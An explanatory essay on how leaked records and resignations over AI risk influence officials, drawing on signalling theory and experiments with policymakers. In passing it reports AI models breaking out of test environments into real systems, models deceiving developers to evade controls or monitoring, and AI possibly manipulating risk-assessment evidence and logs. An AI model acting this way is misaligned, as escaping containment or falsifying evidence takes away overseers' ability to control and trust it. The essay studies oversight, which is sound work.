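# Documentary evidence and expressed concern in disclosures about AI risk

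## The two kinds of disclosure and how to measure their effect

Disclosures about AI risk are warnings and records from inside AI companies that bear on the dangers of what those companies build. Governments depend on them because a few firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train and test the most capable models on their own premises, and outsiders mostly learn what happened there from the company or from someone who worked for it. Such firms are usually called frontier developers. California's 2025 AI safety statute, SB 53, sets the threshold at a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The fears of insiders who have come forward since 2023 range from chatbots that harm children to systems that escape human control.

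*Expressed concern* is a person's stated judgement that AI is dangerous, without records that would let others check it. For example, in February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, announced his departure in a public letter warning that "the world is in peril". CNN (2026) noted that he referred to the company only vaguely and did not give his reasons for leaving. A common form of expressed concern is the *extinction estimate*, often called p(doom), which is a person's own estimate of the probability that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity.

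In August 2025, an anonymous Meta employee leaked a 200-page internal document that allowed the company's chatbots to engage children "romantically or sensually", and Meta confirmed that the document existed, according to *Anonymous Sources*, a collection of cases from AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. The leak provided *documentary evidence*, meaning a record made inside a company or by its systems, such as a memo, test result or log, that others can check.

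Documentary evidence and expressed concern differ in what others can check, but that difference doesn't settle who is right. A company can keep thorough, accurate records of a bad test, and a researcher who has no documents may still be better informed than anyone else involved.

Everyday language often doesn't distinguish documentary evidence from expressed concern. The headline of Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, a "whistleblower", though he had set out a broad view that the technology could end humanity. Transparency International U.S. (2025), in a coalition letter on federal preemption, treats the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" and the Meta document as two instances of the same thing. American whistleblower law makes a different distinction. One federal statute cited by LawAI, a legal research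 institute, protects people who have reasonable grounds to think that what they reveal points to a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. A general fear of extinction is substantial enough but may well not be specific enough, while a precise account of one dangerous event could qualify even without a document.

### The records and the people who make them

Three kinds of record matter most: evaluation results, internal memos and incident logs.

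An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon. Staff run the tests, and someone then interprets the scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but finds that none reaches that threshold for AI self-improvement. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Accounts differ on who does the underlying assessment. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the work had gone to several existing teams, while OpenAI responded that it had not disbanded the team.

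Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in-house experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months. Colleagues criticise the draft, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and an oversight trust then receive the report along with the criticism. An investigator would probably want the criticism more than the report, since it would show which weaknesses staff had pointed out before the final decision.

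"Internal memo" is a loose label for policies, strategy papers, emails and chat messages, and almost anyone in a company can write one. Meta's legal and engineering staff and its chief ethicist approved the company's chatbot document. Memos matter most as *evidence of knowledge*, records that show a company knew of a danger before it acted or spoke. Some companies now create such evidence deliberately. Anthropic promises to investigate staff reports that it has broken its own policy, document each report and the findings, and update the board every quarter.

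An *incident log* is a time-stamped record of what an AI system did and what staff did about it. Software typically writes the first part and people write the second. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law. The framework has separate parts on detecting and triaging incidents, investigating them, and reporting them externally. Anthropic plans to go further and log all its critical AI development, using AI to search the logs for suspicious conduct by people or models. Anthropic acknowledges that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, they might also manipulate the evidence. The reliability of a log therefore depends on how well it is protected from the system whose behaviour it records.

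### How a record gets out

Any of these records can reach an official by four routes, and each route filters the record differently.

In a *leak*, an insider chooses the pages, so the official may see a damning paragraph without the reply that followed it. In a *publication*, the company decides what to release. Anthropic publishes a redacted Risk Report, discloses that each redaction exists, and lets at least 200 employees read the full text, so many people could criticize a misleading public version. Companies do publish unflattering information. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

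*Compelled* records are those that an official or a statute demands. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from California's public records act, and the public gets only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027, so an official could act on a report that the public doesn't know about. The law also defines these incidents narrowly. If a model escapes control but injures nobody and does no catastrophic damage, the incident counts only if the model deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring, did so outside a test designed to provoke deception, and thereby showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

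Finally, outsiders can *reconstruct* what happened from interviews, technical traces or access that the company grants. In 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut safety tests from months to days. METR, an independent evaluator that had worked with OpenAI, corroborated the story, according to AIWI.

As AIWI describes its sources, that story was not based on a document, but it is not an extinction estimate either. Many disclosures fall between the two kinds in this way. Daniel Kokotajlo, an organiser of the 2024 open letter, made one specific complaint in the press, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it, as the journalist Casey Newton recounted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. A record could settle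 the dispute, but none accompanied the complaint.

It is sensible to sort such disclosures claim by claim. A statement about a particular event is not documentary evidence until someone obtains the record, but officials with the power to demand records can use it to identify which one to request. A judgement is still an expression of concern when more people share it. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly called Coxon correct. This gave officials a second expert opinion but still no record to inspect.

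### Five levels of official response

People who say that a disclosure "moved officials" may mean that a senator posted about it or that a government shut something down. The phrase is unclear unless they also state the level of official response.

| Level | What the official does | Who can usually do it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public statement | Speaks, writes an open letter or proposes a bill | Any official |
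| 2. Formal inquiry | Opens an investigation, demands records or searches premises | Legislative committees, regulators, attorneys general, police |
| 3. Enforcement or lawsuit | Sues, fines or prosecutes under existing law | Attorneys general, regulators, prosecutors |
| 4. Binding rule | Enacts a statute or regulation | Legislatures, regulators, presidents and ministers within their powers |
| 5. Ordered halt | Orders a company to stop training, using or releasing a model | Presidents, ministers, some regulators, courts |

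The measured effect of the Meta leak depends on which level of official response is counted. After the leak, 44 state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states, wrote to AI companies, which is level one. A Senate investigation and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, are level two. None of these has yet led to a fine or a law. Meta also rewrote its policy, but that is a company change, not an official response. People who count the effects of whistleblowing often mix the two. AIWI finds that all six of its cases with named whistleblowers had some effect on the company, but only two directly influenced new legislation.

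The top level needs to separate halts to release from halts to training. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities similar. Both were halts to release, and nothing in Fortune's account suggests that either company had to stop training, which is what many of the people who resign are asking for.

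The order of the levels is also rough. A large lawsuit can cost a company more than a weak statute, and a president can reach level five without passing through the other four. A legislator, by contrast, can give a speech immediately but needs a majority to do anything binding.

### The claim under test

Many people who follow these disclosures believe that documents would sway officials where estimates of extinction risk and resignations have not. Newton came close to this view in 2024, when he expected sceptics to treat the open letter as one more warning from "AI doomers" who offer no compelling evidence. He also complained that its signers failed to connect their worries to particular products and decisions. This may be because, as he reported, their contracts forbade them to say more.

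The first part of the claim, the historical one, is that statements have failed. That looks doubtful at level one. Coxon's letter drew more than 100 million views and brought three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same legislation, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). But a bill with three backers is not binding, so the claim could still hold at level four. The second part is counterfactual and concerns what officials would have done with documents they mostly did not have. That is hard to establish for three reasons.

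One difficulty is the shortage of cases. The closest thing to a systematic sample is in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, for which Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 whistleblowers at random from public lists. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri and Baker acknowledge that the lists favour famous cases and that every tip in the sample succeeded. Successes alone can't show whether documents help a tip succeed, because the failed tips may have had documents too. Beri and Baker would have liked to include failed tips and unreported wrongdoing, but such cases seldom become public.

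AIWI's sixteen anonymous AI cases allow a crude comparison. Going by its descriptions, four clearly rest on internal documents, and three of those preceded a formal inquiry or something stronger. Among the other twelve, AIWI lists criminal investigations after one and letters or "scrutiny" from members of Congress after three more. This slightly favours the claim, but the numbers are tiny. The subject matter, rather than the documents, may also explain the difference. The three document cases that drew a strong response all concerned sexual or antisemitic chatbot output, while the fourth, about OpenAI's reluctance to publish research on job losses, drew no official response that AIWI records. AIWI's attributions are also uncertain. In one newsletter, it credits Kokotajlo's case with influencing SB 53 but concedes that the direct link is unknown.

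Disclosures also overlap. By the time Coxon resigned, officials had already heard about the summer's model break-outs, including the one at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nine days after his post, OpenAI announced six more instances of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour, according to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026). Three senators had already come together by then, so OpenAI's announcement cannot explain why they did. The earlier disclosures might explain it, at least in part, and so might their combination with Coxon's post, because a frightening letter may affect people more when they have just read an incident report.

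The third difficulty is that documents tend to emerge after disasters, which makes it hard to tell whether the documents or the disaster prompted a response. Incident logs record things that have already gone wrong, and investigators look for memos after somebody is hurt. French police raided xAI's offices days after the Washington Post published former employees' accounts and internal documents about Grok, the company's chatbot. But police seldom plan a raid on a large company in days, and the sexualised images at issue were already a public scandal. AIWI's timeline is consistent with either the documents or the images having prompted the raid.

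The effect of a disclosed document can be partly separated from the effects of the harm and public anger surrounding it. If an attorney general quotes a memo in a complaint, the memo contributed to the complaint, even if public anger motivated the lawsuit. Disasters that left no revealing documents are useful comparisons, as are damning documents that surfaced before anyone was harmed. When officials do not explain why they acted, the order of events is often the only evidence left. This evidence is weak for 2026, when so much happened that almost every event came shortly after another.

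## Why a record can persuade an official who cannot judge the science

A senator or attorney general who hears that an AI system is dangerous usually can't test the claim, and won't learn enough machine learning to do so before having to decide. The official can still ask whether the speaker would have said the same thing if it were false. Economists have studied that question since the 1970s, mostly with salesmen and job applicants in mind. Their work gives good reason to expect a memo to persuade where a warning does not. It also implies that a memo may be of almost no use on the question that worries many of the people who resign.

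### Cheap talk

*Cheap talk* is a statement that a speaker can make without giving anything up and that nobody can check. An extinction estimate from someone who risks nothing by giving it is a clear example. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such statements can still be informative, because listeners act on them and the speaker has to live with the results. They imagine a company with two openings, one demanding and one not, and an applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. If she would be stressed in a job too hard for her and bored in one too easy, she has no reason to lie, and the company can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays more, the company learns nothing when she says she is able.

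Most people who warn governments have some reason to exaggerate and some reason not to. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this situation. A well-informed sender observes a number, such as how dangerous a system is, and sends a message to a receiver, whose action then affects both of them. In equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender reveals only a range in which the number lies.

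Suppose danger is measured from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely at first, and a researcher wants officials to act as if the danger were 10 points higher than it is. Exact figures can't be credible. If officials took them at face value, the researcher would add 10, officials would learn to subtract 10, and the researcher would then add 20. But two vague messages can be credible. Officials take "low" to mean 0 to 30 and act on the midpoint, 15, and they take "high" to mean 30 to 100 and act on 65. A researcher who believes the danger is 20 would like officials to act on 30. Since 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, the researcher does better by honestly saying "low". If the researcher's bias were only 5 points, three messages could be credible. If it were 25 points or more, officials should ignore the researcher.

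On this model, the difference between an extinction estimate of 15% and one of 20% may carry no information beyond "high". If a campaigner wants a halt whatever the facts are, an official learns nothing even from "high", because cheap talk conveys no information when the sender always wants the same action (lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, 2024).

The model assumes that officials know how biased the speaker is, which is a strong assumption when the speaker is a stranger who has just left an AI company. According to Farrell and Rabin, officials can start from the ordinary meaning of the words and ask why the speaker would want them to be believed. An employee whose income depends on the company has a reason to reassure, so a warning from her should count for more than the same warning from a campaigner. By the same reasoning, a company's unsupported statement that its AI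 model is safe deserves little weight. Farrell and Rabin also suspect that people lie less than game theory predicts, so an official who applied the theory strictly would probably be too suspicious.

### Costly signals

A *costly signal* is an act, such as giving up shares, that few people would perform unless they meant it. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed that a signal separates two kinds of people only if it costs more for the kind it is meant to screen out. In the paper's example, one group of workers produces 1 and another produces 2, and employers cannot tell them apart. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5, counting effort as well as money. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, studying would cost the less productive workers 1.5 for a gain of 1, so they don't do it, but it costs the more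 productive workers only 0.75, so they do. Education then separates the two groups perfectly, even though it teaches them nothing in this example. If the requirement were below 1 unit, both groups would meet it and employers still couldn't tell them apart.

Forfeited equity, such as Coxon's, seems to meet Spence's condition for a signal of sincerity, because shares in an AI company are worth less to someone who expects AI to kill everyone than to someone who expects it to make shareholders rich. Spence also counts psychic costs, and a frightened employee may find it painful to stay. An opportunist who only wants attention would bear the full loss. But giving up shares is also easier for a researcher who is already rich or has a better offer elsewhere, so the size of the sacrifice is weak evidence of sincerity without some idea of the person's other wealth and job prospects.

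Spence's employers eventually learn how productive each recruit is, and they correct their beliefs before the next round of hiring. An official sees few resignations over AI and may wait decades to learn whether any of the fears behind them were justified, so the official can only guess how well sacrifice indicates good judgement. There is also no obvious reason why it should, since someone who sincerely but mistakenly expects a catastrophe will give up shares as readily as someone who is right.

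### Records that others can check

In the models of Grossman and Milgrom, the sender can hold information back but can't lie about it, because the receiver can check. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses the example of a seller with closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If the seller doesn't say how many apples are in a box, buyers conclude that there are none, because a seller with three could have truthfully said "at least three" and charged more. If the label reads "at least six", they conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and does best to disclose everything.

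Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, an attitude Milgrom called "extreme skepticism". He noted that this kind of model also fits a regulated firm dealing with its regulator.

Checking whether a record is genuine requires much less expertise than judging the science. An official who can't tell whether a test score is alarming can still find out whether a memo is genuine, for instance by asking the company, as happened when Meta confirmed its chatbot rules. If the company's engineers wrote in the memo that the score was alarming, the official can rely on their judgement. The engineers were writing for colleagues and had no reason to exaggerate to influence a government they didn't expect to read it, though they may have had other reasons, such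 as a fight over budgets. Both a memo and a warning contain opinions, and the memo's main advantage is probably that it wasn't written for the official.

An official can infer a lot from a company's silence, but only if the official knows that the company has the information. In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and Milgrom assumes that the buyer can detect concealment. A developer that never ran a test can truthfully say that it has no results, and one that ran the test secretly can say the same with little risk. If officials punish silence only when they know a test took place, companies have a reason not to test.

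Grossman also says that his result fails when disclosure is costly. An AI company's full logs may contain trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. OpenAI's refusal to hand over logs of the Hugging Face break-in therefore counts against the company only to the extent that these risks don't explain it. Similarly, a researcher who resigns and warns of danger without producing documents may have none, or may have signed a contract that forbids sharing them.

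Officials must also know what to ask for. Grossman observes that a house has so many possible defects that a buyer may not know what to ask, and he thinks broad disclosure laws exist for this reason. But he warns that such laws can lead sellers to disclose so much that the important facts get lost. The theory also holds only if the audience is suspicious of missing information. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which senders withheld unfavourable information and many receivers were not suspicious enough of the gaps unless they got repeated feedback. Officials who seldom deal with AI companies get little such feedback.

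### A worked example

The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. In the odds form that Milgrom uses, Bayes' rule is a multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

As an illustration, suppose an official initially gives a 5% probability, or odds of 1 to 19, to the claim that a developer knowingly runs unsafe tests. If a researcher resigns in protest, and this evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2, the odds become 2 to 19, or a probability of about 9.5%. If the evidence were instead an authentic memo with a likelihood ratio of 40, the odds would become 40 to 19, or a probability of about 68%.

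A ratio of 2 could arise as follows. An alarming test result circulates at half of the companies that knowingly run unsafe tests and at a tenth of the others. A researcher who has seen such a result has a 6.5% chance of resigning publicly within a year. A researcher who hasn't seen one has a 1.5% chance, because people also leave over quarrels, exhaustion or a more general fear of AI. The overall chance of a resignation is therefore 4% if the claim is true and 2% if it is false.

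A leaked memo might show a manager acknowledging that a test is unsafe and ordering it to go ahead. Perhaps 20% of the companies where this happens would put it in writing and have it leak. At perhaps 0.5% of other companies, a message that reads the same way would leak because somebody phrased it carelessly or because staff later made the test safe. On these figures, such a leak is 40 times as likely at a company that knowingly ordered an unsafe test as at one that didn't. The ratio is high mainly because innocent companies rarely produce such a message, and it would fall sharply if they often did.

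The official's starting point matters as well:

| Initial probability | After a resignation (ratio 2) | After an ambiguous memo (ratio 10) | After a clear, authentic memo (ratio 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 29% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 34% | 68% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 91% |

Suppose the official would open a formal inquiry at 30% and order a halt at 80%. If the official starts at 5%, the resignation justifies neither step, while the clear memo justifies an inquiry but not a halt. An official who starts at 20% would open an inquiry after the resignation alone, and one who starts at 1% would narrowly decline to open one even after reading the memo. Two rational officials can therefore respond differently to the same document.

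### Ten colleagues and one test result

If one resignation doubles the odds, ten resignations double them ten times only if each is independent of the others, given the truth about the company. That would multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the official's estimate from 5% to 98%. But colleagues on one team have usually read the same reports and discussed them.

Suppose that all ten work on the team that would have seen the alarming test result. The first resignation raises the official's probability that the company knowingly runs unsafe tests to 9.5%, as before. The second raises it to about 16% and the third to 19%, but after all ten it is still just under 21%. Each resignation makes it more likely that the team saw something alarming, and less likely that the first person to leave had merely fallen out with a manager. Once the official is sure that the test result exists, further resignations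 add nothing. The result is five times as common at companies that knowingly run unsafe tests, so it has a likelihood ratio of 5, and the resignations of people who rely on it cannot have a higher combined ratio, however many there are. Seeing the result would have persuaded the official as much as all ten resignations did.

Opinions strengthen one another when they rest on separate evidence. Two teams with unrelated test results could raise the official's estimate well above 21%. The official therefore learns more by asking the signers of an open letter what each of them saw than by counting them. It also helps to ask how many colleagues saw the same thing and stayed, though some may have stayed for the money.

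The same ceiling applies when a researcher who resigns also gives up equity. If 3% of researchers who saw the test result would resign and give up their shares, but only 0.3% of those who didn't see it would, a resignation with that sacrifice has a ratio of about 2.9 and raises the official's estimate to 13% instead of 9.5%. Even if nobody ever gave up shares without having seen the result, the estimate would reach only 21%. The sacrifice could also add nothing, because a researcher with a general dread of AI may find it just as easy to give up shares as a colleague who saw the test result.

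### What a memo leaves unproven

The ratio of 40 assumed that the memo was genuine. Suppose there is also a 1.5% chance that somebody circulates a convincing forgery, whether or not the company is guilty. The ratio then drops to about 11, and the official puts the probability of guilt at 36% rather than 68%. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places checkable disclosure and cheap talk at two ends of a continuum, and a document moves towards the cheap talk end as convincing forgeries get easier to make.

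A genuine memo can mislead too, because the leaker chose it. If one innocent message in 1,000 happens to read like an admission, a leaker who searches 1,000 messages at an innocent company has a 63% chance of finding at least one. Milgrom analysed a version of this problem, in which a buyer can take in only a few pieces of data and the salesman shows the most favourable ones. The buyer can protect himself by assuming that everything left out is no better than the weakest item shown. An official with three damning pages should likewise assume that the rest of the file is no more damning than the mildest one, and should ask the company for the replies to those messages.

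Even a complete and authentic file mostly proves how people behaved. The memo in the example makes it much more likely that a developer knowingly ran an unsafe test, but companies might write such memos almost as often if AI never escapes human control as if it does. If the memo were 1.1 times as likely in a world where AI escapes control, an official who started with a 5% estimate of that outcome would end at about 5.5%. A memo can't record an event that hasn't happened, and while test results can support some steps of the argument for extinction risk, such as that a model deceives its developers, somebody still has to judge what follows from those steps.

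An expert's judgement may be well founded and still impossible to prove to an outsider. Grossman mentions a doctor who knows he is the best but can't show it to a patient at reasonable cost. Grossman's solution is a warranty, under which the seller pays if things go wrong. Researchers who predict extinction can't offer much of a warranty, since nobody could collect on a bet about it if they were right. An official who wants to act before the danger occurs may have little except expert judgement to go on, and would do better to ask what that judgement is based on than to wait for a memo.

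## What experiments show about how officials respond to evidence

An official who followed Bayes' rule would learn far more from a clear memo than from a resignation. Real officials are busier and less consistent. Over the past decade or so, researchers have run experiments on mayors, councillors, legislators and civil servants to see how they use evidence. Most of these experiments used evaluations of ordinary public programmes, such as school meals. None showed officials a leaked AI record or compared an expert's probability of catastrophe with a documented incident, but they can still show whether officials act on evidence at all, and when they ignore it.

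### Whether officials act on evidence

The best evidence that information changes what a government does comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) invited 881 of 1,818 mayors at a national convention, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. A presenter described trials in which such letters had made more people pay, and the mayors took home a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors phoned the town halls without knowing which mayors had been invited. About 32% of the municipalities whose mayors were not invited used reminder letters. Attending the session raised a municipality's likelihood of using them by an estimated 10 percentage points.

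The estimate's standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from about zero to 21 points. Because only 38% of the invited mayors came, each invitation added roughly four points.

Reminder letters are also cheap, easy to send and politically harmless, and Hjort and colleagues expect evidence to have less influence on policies without these advantages. A request for a company's records is more like a reminder letter than an order to halt is. The researchers also concede that a recommendation without evidence might have worked just as well. The experiment therefore shows that a trusted organisation can change policy by telling mayors about research, but not that the mayors acted because of the findings.

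A second Brazilian experiment looked more closely at beliefs. 764 officials, mostly mayors, guessed how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores in their own municipality. They then bid to see the result of a real trial, offering lottery tickets worth about $36 on average. After seeing the result, they typically moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it.

The officials gave more weight to large trials, but not nearly enough. One American trial had 38 times as many participants as another, so under Bayes' rule it should have had 38 times the weight relative to the officials' own guesses. They gave it about five times the weight. About 28% didn't change their guess, although the coarse steps of the answer scale may have hidden small changes.

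Officials also listen to experts whose work they can't check. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (2021), Lee gave American state and local policymakers established expert findings on three policy debates, and they updated their positions across party lines. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues confirmed this result when they reran the analysis in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*. A more recent experiment with American local officials, described in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, also found that strong evidence can shift attitudes.

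Lee's result suggests that documents aren't the only evidence that can influence officials, because the officials saw conclusions rather than internal records. But those conclusions were well established, whereas researchers disagree widely about the chance that AI will cause extinction. An official who trusts experts in general still has to decide which ones to trust.

### When prior views get in the way

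Danish councillors were much worse at interpreting evidence when it touched on ideology. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues surveyed 954 of them, 39% of Denmark's city councillors, for *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2017). Some saw a table of invented figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools. One school had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied, and the other had 47 and 9. The second school did better, with 84% satisfied against 77%, but the first had more satisfied parents, so a quick glance could mislead. Other councillors saw similar figures for two road maintenance suppliers.

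The researchers labelled the two options either "A" and "B" or "public" and "private". Whether private firms should provide public services is a long-running dispute in Danish politics, and the councillors had already stated their views on it.

| What the councillors saw | Share who picked the better performer |
|---|---|
| Labels A and B | 73–77% |
| Public and private labels, with figures that fitted their views | 84–98% |
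| Public and private labels, with figures most at odds with their views | 38–61% |

This pattern is called *motivated reasoning*, in which people interpret information to reach the conclusion they prefer. Danish citizens showed a broadly similar bias. *Motivated reasoning and policy information* found politicians more resistant than the general public to attempts to reduce this bias.

In another experiment, giving councillors more evidence did not reduce the effect of their prior views. They saw one, three or five lines of figures about two providers of rehabilitation, all showing the same provider to be better. When the private provider was better, the gap in correct answers between councillors who favoured private provision and those who favoured public provision grew from 28 points with one line to 50 points with five. Most of the increase came from supporters of private provision answering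 correctly more often, while supporters of public provision hardly changed. When the public provider was better, the gap grew by about as much, but that increase was not statistically significant.

The figures were fictitious and the councillors had little at stake, so they may have treated the question as a chance to express an opinion. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, two of the researchers, Dahlmann and Petersen, also think that unambiguous evidence wins politicians over if it persists for long enough, since denying it would eventually damage their credibility. Their experiment took only a few minutes, so it couldn't test that.

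It is less clear why the Danish councillors resisted evidence when the officials in Brazil and the United States did not. Hjort and colleagues looked for confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence more readily when it supports an existing belief, and found none on average. That may be because their subject was less ideological, but this can't explain Lee's result, which held across party lines. A more likely explanation is that the Danish councillors had to work out the answer themselves, while Lee's policymakers were given the conclusion. Councillors who liked the misleading first impression had no reason to do the division that would have corrected it.

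If that is right, a sceptical official can easily misread a raw incident log or a table of test scores. A memo in which the company's engineers call a result dangerous is harder to misread, though the official could still dismiss the engineers. A leaker with a thousand pages would probably do better to point to the page that states the conclusion than to rely on volume.

Officials may also be surer of their views than they should be. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, questioned 400 people, mostly at development bank workshops and headquarters. Only 21% were policymakers, and the rest were researchers and aid agency staff. Compared with the researchers, the policymakers expected development programmes to work better and were more certain of this, although they reported knowing less about them.

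The respondents as a whole gave more weight to results that were better than they expected than to worse ones. If the same were true of AI, a government counting on it for growth would underreact to a bad safety test. But Hjort and colleagues found no such asymmetry among Brazilian officials, and research on the public suggests that it can be reversed. *How people update beliefs about climate change* reports that people who already firmly believed in man-made climate change responded far more to unexpected bad news than to unexpected good news. An official who already fears AI might similarly give more weight to an alarming record than to a reassuring one.

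It is unclear how many legislators have fixed views on AI. *How new issues become polarized*, which draws on a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 American states, describes early AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan but raises the possibility that this won't last. Legislators would probably give records a fairer reading before the parties take sides than a few years later.

### Large numbers and small probabilities

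Warnings about extinction rely on the size of the possible harm, but officials respond weakly to it. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked American federal employees for the highest cost at which they would fund each of six hypothetical programmes. The 192 participants came from 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*. The descriptions varied in how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it improved the final outcome or only an intermediate one.

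Toma and Bell measured the *elasticity* of the answers, which is roughly the percentage change in the amount offered when the impact rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 1, officials would offer twice as much for twice the impact. Their elasticity was 0.33, so doubling the impact raised the offer by only about 26%. In a separate sample of 500 members of the public, the elasticity was 0.21.

If the pattern held at much larger scales, which nobody has tested, a harm to a thousand times as many people would seem only about ten times as important. A warning that everyone may die would then outweigh a report of harm to a few thousand people by much less than the ratio of people affected. Some of the low elasticity may reflect genuine preferences, since an official may value launching a programme whatever its size. But the elasticity rose to 0.59 when officials saw two similar programmes side by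 side, and to 0.53 when they saw the yearly cost per person, so it must have been low partly because the numbers were hard to judge. Similarly, a test result might mean more to a senator when shown next to the previous model's result.

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, holds that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, as Vivalt and Coville note. On this account, a legislator who hears that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction would worry more than the number warrants, but wouldn't worry ten times as much on hearing 10%. Kahneman and Tversky developed the theory from choices between gambles with stated odds, made mostly by students rather than officials. Unlike the participants, who had no reason to doubt the odds they were given, a legislator can dismiss an extinction estimate as made up.

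People also pay too little attention to how reliable a number is. Vivalt and Coville showed respondents results with either narrow or wide confidence intervals, the ranges in which the true effect plausibly lies. The width influenced respondents less than it should have. They came closer to Bayes' rule when they saw sample sizes instead. An official might therefore grasp a hypothetical finding such as "the model deceived its testers in 30 of 1,000 runs" more easily than a rate with a margin of error.

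Uncertainty did affect how the respondents divided real funds in Vivalt and Coville's experiment. Those who saw wide confidence intervals allocated 8.4 percentage points less to cash transfer programmes and 5.7 points more to further research. Officials who hear extinction estimates ranging from almost nothing to near certainty may similarly decide to fund a study, though this is seldom the response that people who resign hope for.

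### Stories against facts

Stories and expert information had similar effects in the only one of these experiments to compare them on legislators with AI as the subject. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. Some offices received a story about AI, some received expert information, and others received only a description of the think tank. Compared with that last group, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. Schiff and Schiff regard the two as equally effective, although campaigners often assume that one vivid case will move a politician more than any amount of data.

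Engagement meant clicking on a link or signing up for or attending a webinar, so the experiment measured attention, which falls short of even the lowest level of official response. It also took place a year before the release of ChatGPT. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy engaged more, which suggests that such emails might get less engagement now that many states have passed AI laws.

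The contrast between stories and expert information also doesn't match the one between warnings and documents. Schiff and Schiff (2024) explain in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* that one of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others can check that event, which makes the story more like an incident record than an extinction estimate. A good incident log is both a story and technical evidence, and the experiment can't show whether the combination works better than either alone.

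Policymakers seem more likely to engage with evidence when the sender tells their own story than when the story is about someone else. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes five trials in which Penn State researchers sent thousands of emails about substance use to federal and state policymakers. In the first two, policymakers clicked on the attached fact sheet more often when the sender described their own experience of substance use or their reasons for studying it. In later trials, a story about somebody else didn't help and sometimes reduced engagement. Elizabeth Long, who led the research, suspects that second-hand stories seem inauthentic.

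This slightly favours former employees who describe what they saw over campaign groups that retell it. It may also give a resignation letter an advantage over a leaked file, which can reach an official without a named person behind it. But the researchers chose these policymakers because they were already interested in substance use, and hostile readers may react differently.

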